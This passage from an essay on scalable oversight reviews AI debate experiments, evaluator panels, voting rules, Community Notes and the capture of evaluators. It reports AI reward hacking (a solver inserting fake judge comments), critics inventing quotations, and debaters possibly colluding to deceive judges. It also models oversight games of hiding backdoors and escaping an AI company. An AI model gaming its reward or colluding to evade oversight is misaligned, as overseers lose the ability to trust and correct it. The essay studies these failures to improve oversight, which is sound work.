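Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, mostly because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Among sceptics, debate's lead was 4.7 points, which may be due to chance. A test of whether the two groups responded differently was also inconclusive.

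When a single AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had begun with the right one kept it in only 39.5% of sessions. Sceptics kept it in 60.9%, perhaps because people who distrust official advice also distrust advice from an AI.

Debate was less good at correcting judges who were confidently wrong. It corrected a third of the mistaken first answers that judges held with strong confidence, even though one side had presented evidence against those answers. Consultancy corrected 41.9%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

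*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study with 507 people and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after) but made people more confident.

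The debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Comparing the final scores is more cautious and puts debate about nine points ahead. Even after a debate, these judges were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

AI judges were less consistent. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief before judging. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true, and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. Debate seems to have strengthened whichever belief the judge started with. In contrast, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told judges both to stay in character and to change their minds for a good enough reason, so these results may partly reflect how each model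 handled conflicting instructions.

When the judges had no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers should probably test cheap AI judges on debates before replacing human judges with them.

Bias can also come from the debate itself. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that tricks such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. They also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second.

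### When the judge simply defers

A judge has good reason to be suspicious of a consultant that is wrong half the time. But real AI systems are usually right, so a judge may accept their answers without much thought and still look successful.

In a 2022 study, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered exam questions better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, re-examines the transcripts. On the factual exam, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages at all. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

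A person can outscore a model without examining any of its arguments if she trusts herself when she knows the answer and the model when she doesn't. Suppose she knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, so that she scores 47.5% alone. The model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not she knows the answer. With the model's help she scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%, because she knows some answers that the model gets wrong. If the model improves to 99%, she scores 99.3%, barely more than the model alone. This strategy never catches an error on a question she couldn't already answer, as scalable oversight requires her to do.

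This explanation doesn't fit the other half of the 2022 study, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read. There, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it freely scored 69%. Those who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73%, not reliably different from the model's score.

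In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that such answers were usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

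GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants with the list of suggested questions scored 73% and those without it 74%, so on average neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for those. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took this as confirmation. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

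These experiments did not test a full debate, so they don't show that debate would fail, but they do set a higher standard for it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model. A release panel may face the same problem, since it usually learns at the start that the developer considers the model safe. If the panel then looks for flaws and finds none, it could become more confident than the search justifies.

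### Letting the systems change sides

Debate requires one system to keep defending a wrong answer even if it can see the mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes that the systems settle the dispute themselves. In its procedure, called Disagreement Resolution, they look for the crux of their disagreement, as people do in adversarial collaboration.

1. Two AI consultants answer a question separately and give their reasons.
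2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the premise or step that divides them.
3. Each reconsiders how likely the two answers are, then either keeps its own or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree or reach five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

The exchange can end with both consultants on the right answer, both on a wrong one, or the two still divided. The judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, so if q is the chance that she picks the right side of an unresolved dispute,

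P(judge is right) ≈ P(both end up right) + P(still divided) × q.

In a debate, neither side can concede, so the judge's accuracy is roughly q, which is close to one half for a very weak judge. Disagreement Resolution therefore does better than debate when the consultants are better than the judge at settling the question.

Yuyang Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, scored 19.6% without help, 49.2% with debate, and 62.1% with Disagreement Resolution, which won 10 of 12 comparisons.

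Two other figures make this result less impressive. Judges who read separate arguments from the two consultants, with no discussion between them, scored 57.0%. Always siding with the generally stronger consultant would have scored 64.6%, although a judge might not know which consultant that was. The benefit also depended on having a weak judge; with stronger judges, debate did about three points better.

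The judges rarely had to settle a disagreement, because both pairs of consultants reached agreement at least 96% of the time. GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. In most of the remaining errors, the consultants must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call the agreement trap.

In some of these agreements, the model seems to have given in rather than been persuaded. Based on the published figures, GPT-4o abandoned the right answer at 86% of the turns where it held one and a wrong answer at 87%, so it was about equally likely to change its answer whether or not it was right. Kimi K2 was more selective, giving up right answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48%.

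All this assumes that the consultants generally follow their instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest system would undermine debate and Disagreement Resolution to a similar degree. I think Disagreement Resolution is more exposed, because a dishonest system only has to persuade its partner to switch, and a partner as accommodating as GPT-4o would be easy to persuade. In a debate, the honest system keeps arguing to the end, so the judge at least hears the case for the right answer.

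The procedure could still help evaluators who trust the systems' honesty but not their competence. The 62.1% figure is not evidence about systems that might be trying to deceive the evaluators.

### Using verdicts to train a model

So far the judge's verdict has only decided who was right, but in the original proposal it also trains the systems.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, measured the quality of such verdicts without training a model on them. One AI system solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, there was no critic, and the system that produced the solution defended it. The researchers scored judges by averaging how well they identified correct solutions and how well they identified incorrect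 ones.

The critic improved that score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad solutions, as the judge's false approval rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points in the three successful pairings. These gains were measured against open consultancy, so debate has now outperformed this harder baseline, though only with AI judges and checkable answers.

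The critic helped when it spotted incorrect solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its criticisms. In the unsuccessful pairings, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as evidence without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement, so one independent criticism may be enough for this kind of task. The critic could also agree with the solution, which makes the procedure less adversarial than the 2018 proposal.

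In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model that stayed fixed during training. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which was rewarded more the less the judge believed the solution.

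Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model trained on the correct answers scored 77.3%. The steadiness is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall.

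The critic also had to be restrained, because in early trials without a word limit it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply improved both the verdicts and the solver's accuracy.

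Rewards also proved stronger than instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to attack as hard as possible, but after training both groups nitpicked and rarely conceded. This could be a serious problem for Disagreement Resolution, which relies on systems following instructions to seek the truth. Its experiments involved no training, so they couldn't show whether systems would still follow those instructions after training. The effect can also be helpful. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction because solving the problem properly was an easier way to win.

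### As the gap in ability grows

Most of these experiments used debaters only somewhat more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They had many pairs of AI models play four games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to enforce it, and gave each model a chess-style rating for each role.

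They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every link has to hold, so if each holds with probability 90%, a chain of five succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The table shows the estimated success of such chains when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. In chess, a player 400 points ahead would expect to score about 91%.

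| Game | What the overseen system tries to do | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Win over the judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid detection by a group that votes on whom to expel | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Hide a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more capable models made better judges but not noticeably more successful debaters. That is encouraging, but debate's lead over the other games is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would also be right half the time. On one of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did hardly any better. The estimated success rates also fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

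Engels and colleagues assume that the two debaters really oppose each other. Advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, especially if both are copies of the same model. Rewarding the winner gives each debater a reason to betray the other, but this incentive may not be enough if they share an aim they value more than the reward.

### A judge with a stake in the verdict

The judges in these experiments may have been biased, but they had no reason to want a wrong answer. A captured judge does, and debate gives her no reason to follow the better arguments it can provide.

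Suppose the consultant on the panel of five is the judge. Approving the model will keep her £50,000 contract. If the model turns out to be unsafe and someone shows that she ignored the evidence, she will lose £200,000 in other work. She thinks there is a 5% chance of that if the model is unsafe. Even if a debate makes her certain that the model is unsafe, she expects to lose only 0.05 × £200,000, or £10,000, by approving it. That is less than the £50,000 she would keep, so she still approves it.

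Publishing the debate might change the judge's verdict, because outsiders could see which objections she had left unanswered. In this example, she would reject a model she knew to be unsafe once the chance of exposure passed 25%. But this would work only if outsiders understood the arguments and the developer let them see confidential evidence.

A dishonest judge does more damage if her verdicts also train the debaters. If she approves every model whatever she hears, the system that argues against release loses every time, however strong its objections. Training then gives it no incentive to look for real flaws, so an honest judge who later replaced her might hear a much weaker case against release.

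## Combining the verdicts of evaluators who disagree

A panel of judges is harder to corrupt than a single judge, but it needs a rule for combining several verdicts into one decision. That rule determines how many members a dishonest company would have to corrupt, and how often honest mistakes lead to false approvals or rejections.

### Majority votes and vetoes

The usual argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that his 1785 theorem covers only a choice between two options, and that its assumptions about competence and independence are particularly simple.

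Suppose the model before the panel of five is unsafe, and each evaluator has an 80% chance of recognising this. At least three of them do so with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%.

If the developer captures one member, who then always says "safe", at least three of the other four must recognise the danger, and the probability of a correct verdict falls to 81.9%. If the developer captures two, all three honest members must recognise it, and the probability falls to 51.2%, well below the 80% for one honest evaluator working alone.

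The panel could also change the number of objections needed to block a release. The figures in the table are for evaluators who are right 80% of the time, whether a model is safe or unsafe. The last two columns show what happens when one member always gives the same answer.

| Objections needed to block | Unsafe model approved | Safe model blocked | Unsafe model approved if one member always says "safe" | Safe model blocked if one member always says "unsafe" |
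|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (every member has a veto) | 0.03% | 67.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Two | 0.7% | 26.3% | 2.7% | 59.0% |
| Three (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Five (unanimity) | 67.2% | 0.03% | 100% | 0.2% |

If any one evaluator can veto a model, the most cautious evaluator has the most power, or a competitor who has bribed an evaluator does. If blocking a model requires a unanimous vote, a developer needs only one friend on the panel to guarantee approval. Under majority rule, the evaluator whose view is in the middle has the most power, and that may have been the consultant in the panel's original three-to-two vote.

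The best rule depends on how bad a false approval is compared with a false rejection. If one model in ten is unsafe and the evaluators are honest and independent, majority voting has the lowest expected loss when a false approval is between about 2 and 36 times as bad. Between 36 and 576 times, the panel should let two objections block a release, and above that it should give every member a veto. Two of the five members objected in the original vote, so majority voting would release the model and either of the other rules would block it. The panel therefore has to fix the rule before anyone votes.

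A veto may also change how people vote. An evaluator's veto matters only if the other four have all said "safe". If they voted honestly, their agreement is such strong evidence that the odds still favour safety by 576 to 1 after she counts her own evidence of danger. She might reasonably vote "safe" too, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody reports the danger. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analysed this problem for juries that must be unanimous to convict. In their model, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and a larger jury may even convict more innocent people. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that unanimity works much better when jurors can talk before voting or when disagreement leads to a new trial. A release panel should probably share evidence before the vote and order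 more tests when someone objects.

### Mistakes that evaluators share

These error rates are too optimistic if the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. In a simple model, all five evaluators reach the same verdict on a share c of cases, where that verdict is right 80% of the time, and they judge independently on the rest. The correlation between any two evaluators' errors is then c. If c is 0.4, a majority detects 88.5% of unsafe models instead of 94.2%, and adding more evaluators of the same kind cannot raise this above 92%.

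A shared blind spot weakens vetoes far more. It raises the chance that all five evaluators miss the danger from 0.03% to about 8%, because five people who miss the same things provide little more protection than one.

Researchers often express this loss as a number of effective votes. If n evaluators have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 votes. Their majority was right on 72% of questions, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

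The best single model did at least as well as the whole panel, although an organiser might not know in advance which model that was. The "right" answers were only the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. Panels can still be useful when their members' errors are heavily correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges outperformed each of its members, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

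More capable models do not seem to make more independent evaluators. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. It also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a version of the test with known answers the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

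Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested the newer models GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. On a set of safety questions, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the models' average accuracy of 71%.

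Some of the apparent correlation between models' errors may come from bad tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) traced cases where nearly all of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong to faults in the test. But AI judges also favour models like themselves, which faulty answer keys can't explain.

Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones can help because their mistakes differ. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the panel's effective number of independent votes on general questions doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%, but the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. More independence does not always make up for the loss of competence. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring both independence and competence on a small set of trusted examples before choosing a voting rule. For a release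 panel, those examples could be models with planted flaws.

People share blind spots too, especially if they trained in the same field or read the same report from the developer. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of Condorcet's theorem with more realistic assumptions, in which large groups still do better than small ones but remain fallible.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

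Another way to handle shared bias is to give more weight to agreement between people who normally disagree. This is called bridging, and its largest application is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it has support from raters with different viewpoints.

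The program predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's. The program estimates viewpoints from how people have rated other notes, so nobody has to declare a political view. The program generally shows a note if i_n exceeds 0.40.

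Suppose left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, μ is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous. Ninety people on the left rate note A helpful (1), and ten on the right rate it unhelpful (0). If i_n is the note's helpfulness score and f_n its viewpoint, the equations 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0 give i_n = 0.2, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. Note B is approved by 80% of raters on each side. Its viewpoint is 0 and its i_n is 0.5, so X shows it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains that the real program also penalises large values, and penalises i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoints. A note therefore gets a high i_n only when shared viewpoints can't easily explain its support.

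The notes that X shows seem to be accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by X's own researchers Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), cites an outside study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes and found that only 10% ever appeared, and that 30% of those later disappeared. Once a note was public, people who usually disagreed with its author rated it more harshly. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear.

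Agreement also takes time. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that 88% of health notes never got a verdict. The median time was 10.4 hours for someone to write a health note and another 7.2 hours for the note to get a verdict, if it got one.

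Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple vote, but it can still be manipulated. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published program on simulated raters. When every rater rated every note, the program hid 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on the real site, it hid more than 40% even if all the raters were honest, and a dishonest minority of 5–20% could suppress the notes they targeted. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how people rate. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used real data from X and found that a coordinated group could make a note seem to have support from opposing sides. X has since introduced countermeasures.

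Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes, but only people can rate them. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown to the public. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes were shown, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and published 1,614 notes. Raters on the left, right and centre all found its notes more helpful on average than human notes on the same posts. But fewer of its notes were shown, probably because they tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings.

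X's AI writer is a working example of people with opposing views supervising an AI system, but the comparisons measure approval rather than accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained one of the models behind it on what people had previously found helpful. Like any model trained on human approval, that model could learn to satisfy both sides with a mistake that neither notices.

A release panel couldn't copy the method directly, because five votes on one model are far too few to estimate anyone's viewpoint. An organisation whose evaluators judge hundreds of the same answers could use it, and having every evaluator rate every answer would avoid much of the trouble in Truong and colleagues' simulations. The organisation would also have to decide what happens when the camps disagree. A correct warning will have no effect if it needs support from both camps and only the concerned camp accepts it.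 Requiring both camps to approve a model would let either one hold up a safe model.

X's program also represents each viewpoint with a single number. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) attributes this to X's wish to avoid overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns for real ones. In AI oversight, one number could hardly distinguish people who worry about extinction from those who worry about discrimination or lost jobs.

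### Averaging facts and averaging values

All the calculations so far assume that a model really is safe or unsafe. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of a correct answer the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. When there is a correct answer, averaging the evaluators' estimates is often sensible. If the tester puts the chance of serious harm at 1%, the statistician puts it at 3%, and neither seems better informed, 2% is a reasonable estimate.

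Averaging works much worse for the dispute between the biologist and the alignment researcher, who weigh the errors differently. Suppose she thinks a false approval is 10 times as bad as a false rejection, and he thinks it is 1,000 times as bad. Someone who uses a ratio of R should release the model only if its chance of being unsafe is below 1 / (1 + R). Her limit is therefore 9.1% and his is 0.1%.

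Averaging the two limits gives 4.6%, so a model with a 2% chance of being unsafe would pass. Averaging the two ratios instead gives 505, which means a limit of 0.2%, so the same model would fail. One calculation produces the biologist's verdict and the other produces the researcher's, though both look like a fair compromise. Whoever picks the formula therefore decides whether the model passes, perhaps without realising it. The panel would do better to agree on a probability first and then let someone with the authority to choose the ratio do so openly.

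Developers face the same problem when they train models on feedback from many people. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences, have known since the 1950s that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets every reasonable condition. In 2024 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use this theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it, since they already make those choices whichever training method they use.

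Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when people's preferences differ in ways the training data doesn't record, standard RLHF effectively uses the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Suppose 55% of evaluators prefer answer A to B and B to C, while 45% prefer B to C and C to A. The Borda count ranks B first, even though most evaluators like A best.

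| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 110% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 145% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 45% |

B wins, although most people prefer A to either alternative. B may be a good compromise, because nobody ranks it last. But if the developer had not shown people answer C, A would have won by 55% to 45%. A developer can therefore change which values its model learns by changing which answers people see, without altering anyone's vote.

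Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang (2025) compared training methods by how far the trained model can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. RLHF can fall much further short than a method that looks for a mix of answers that would at least tie with any alternative in a vote. That is a good reason to consider other methods, but choosing average satisfaction as the measure is also a value judgement, because it lets a large benefit to some people outweigh a serious harm to others.

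### Questions on which experts will still disagree

Scalable oversight usually divides a hard question into smaller ones, but this will not always settle disputes between evaluators. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree on some of the smaller questions too, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a different model. People may also be systematically wrong about such questions. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

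Putting the answers back together is also difficult, because they may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is not secretly working against its developers, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Say that the papers would lower the chance of such scheming from 50% to 0.1% if the theory is right, and would leave it at 50% if the theory is wrong. Someone who is 80% confident in the theory should then conclude that the chance is

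0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%,

about a hundred times higher than the papers seem to imply. Every paper could be sound on its own terms, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The AI systems that produce the research may share training data, and the people who review it may share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them appear related. They know of no oversight method that handles this well. Debate, for example, normally treats a claim as a chain of deductions rather than a collection of uncertain and overlapping evidence. Their argument is theoretical, but the measurements of AI judges make it more plausible. A panel could at least ask each evaluator which assumption, if false, would most weaken her verdict. If all five name the same one, the panel should investigate it before counting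 votes.

### When to publish a split verdict

Someone eventually has to decide whether to release the model, but the panel doesn't have to present its verdict as unanimous. Suppose four evaluators put the chance of serious harm at 1% and the alignment researcher puts it at 30%. The average is 6.8%, a figure that none of them believes. It also hides the most useful fact, that one person has either noticed something important or made a large mistake. If a week of further work could show which, the judge should know about the disagreement before deciding.

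A split verdict is most useful when the judge has choices besides yes and no, such as a limited trial or another test. It also helps when people with different amounts at stake will use the result, because a hospital and a video game company could reasonably act differently on the same range of opinions. If the evaluators disagree about values, publishing their probability estimates separately from how bad each considers a wrong approval or a wrong rejection lets readers see whether the disagreement about probability or the one about values decided the vote.

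Publishing dissents also has drawbacks. A developer could quote the majority while its critics quote the dissenter, and evaluators who fear losing their contracts may avoid dissenting in public. Readers may also make too much of ordinary disagreement. Five honest, independent evaluators who are each right 80% of the time would split on about two-thirds of models, and conference reviewers with no obvious reason to cheat also disagreed often. If the evaluators have seen the same evidence, the decision is urgent, and no further test is possible, their best option is probably to vote under a rule they accepted beforehand. They can still publish the dissent alongside the decision, as many courts do.

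When evaluators could be captured, some dissent among them can be reassuring. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that an honest panel and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when they are unanimous. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which by tradition acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict.

The same reasoning applies to the panel of five. Assume that one model in ten is unsafe, and that there is a 5% chance that the developer has captured all five evaluators, in which case they all say "safe". Otherwise, they are honest and independent. After a unanimous "safe", the chance that the model is unsafe is about 1.5%. After a vote of four to one for "safe", it is only about 0.2%, because a captured panel would have been unanimous. A developer that understood this could tell one of the captured evaluators to object, so readers would need to see the dissenter's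 evidence as well as the vote count.

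## Choosing and paying evaluators so that they are not captured

Protection against capture has to start before a panel meets, with rules about who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and who decides what they can see. If a developer has already captured the panel by then, counting its votes can't reveal it.

### Capture without bribery

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A lenient rule may be worth millions to each of a few companies while costing each member of the public almost nothing, so the companies lobby hard and the public barely notices. In one test, Stigler compared American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s and found that states where farmers owned more trucks tended to allow heavier ones. AI fits this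 pattern because a handful of developers gain from an easy evaluation, while the harm from a bad one could fall on everybody.

Stigler was writing about politics, but an evaluator can also depend on a company more directly, most obviously through fees. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. An auditor with that much business at stake has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt, even if nobody offers a bribe.

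An evaluator who refuses fees may still need the company's permission to see unreleased models, and a harsh report could end that access. A tester who hopes to work for a developer one day also won't want a reputation there for being unreasonable. Barnes, METR's founder, writes that METR has to compete with AI companies to hire the same people.

Friends and family can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from leading developers are well suited to evaluating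 models. Both points are reasonable explanations for the ties, but they don't remove them. The legal scholar James Kwak has argued that financial regulators came to share bankers' views partly because they admired bankers and moved in the same circles, which he calls cultural capture.

Dependence on the developer for information is the hardest kind to notice. An evaluator who learns about a model mainly from its developer will tend to ask the questions the developer's account suggests, so even an honest evaluator may miss what it leaves out.

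### What an honest report has to pay

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published in final form in 1986) considers an employer whose supervisor can make a secret deal with the worker she supervises. The worker's output depends on his effort and on how easy the job is. Sometimes the supervisor finds proof that the job was easy. She can hide the proof but can't forge it, and the worker wants her to hide it so that he can pass off easy work as hard work. The employer can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay her to hide it.

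The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who finds a flaw in a model. Let G be the most the developer would spend to keep the flaw hidden, and let each pound it spends on favours be worth k pounds to her. She earns a bonus B for reporting the flaw with proof. If she hides it, somebody finds out with probability p, and she then loses L. In this simple version, honesty pays when

B + pL ≥ kG.

Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw that would delay a launch and cost the developer £10 million. The developer can't pay her cash to hide it, but it can promise future contracts, which are worth 10p to her for every pound they cost the developer. The deal is therefore worth up to £1 million to her. If she has a 20% chance of being exposed and would then lose £2 million, her expected loss is £400,000, so the bonus for reporting the flaw has to be at least £600,000. A strict ban on later contracts and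 jobs might reduce the value to her to 2p per pound. The deal would then be worth at most £200,000, and the risk of exposure would be enough to prevent it without a bonus. A panel can also reduce what a developer would spend on such a deal by choosing milder responses to flaws, such as a limited trial, because a developer will spend less to avoid a small delay than to avoid a rejection.

A developer might also pay the evaluator not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to cover such a deal. Say that a proper search costs the evaluator £50,000 in effort and has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. If she agrees not to search, she saves the effort, and there is no hidden finding for anyone to expose. The bonus must now be at least

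kG + £50,000 / 0.1 = £1.5 million.

The extra £500,000 shrinks if searching is cheap or likely to succeed. This fits Bac and Kucuksenel's conclusion that an employer can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Searching for a model's hidden aims is neither cheap nor likely to succeed, so a deal not to search is probably the greater danger in that case.

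These calculations cover evaluators who know they are being bribed. They don't help with a tester who has sincerely come to share the developer's view of the model, because no bonus will make her report a flaw she doesn't think exists.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that appointment and payment rules can change evaluators' behaviour comes from audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year, and each plant chose and paid its own. The state already limited how many plants an auditor could take on and how many consecutive years an auditor could serve the same plant.

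*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
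2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
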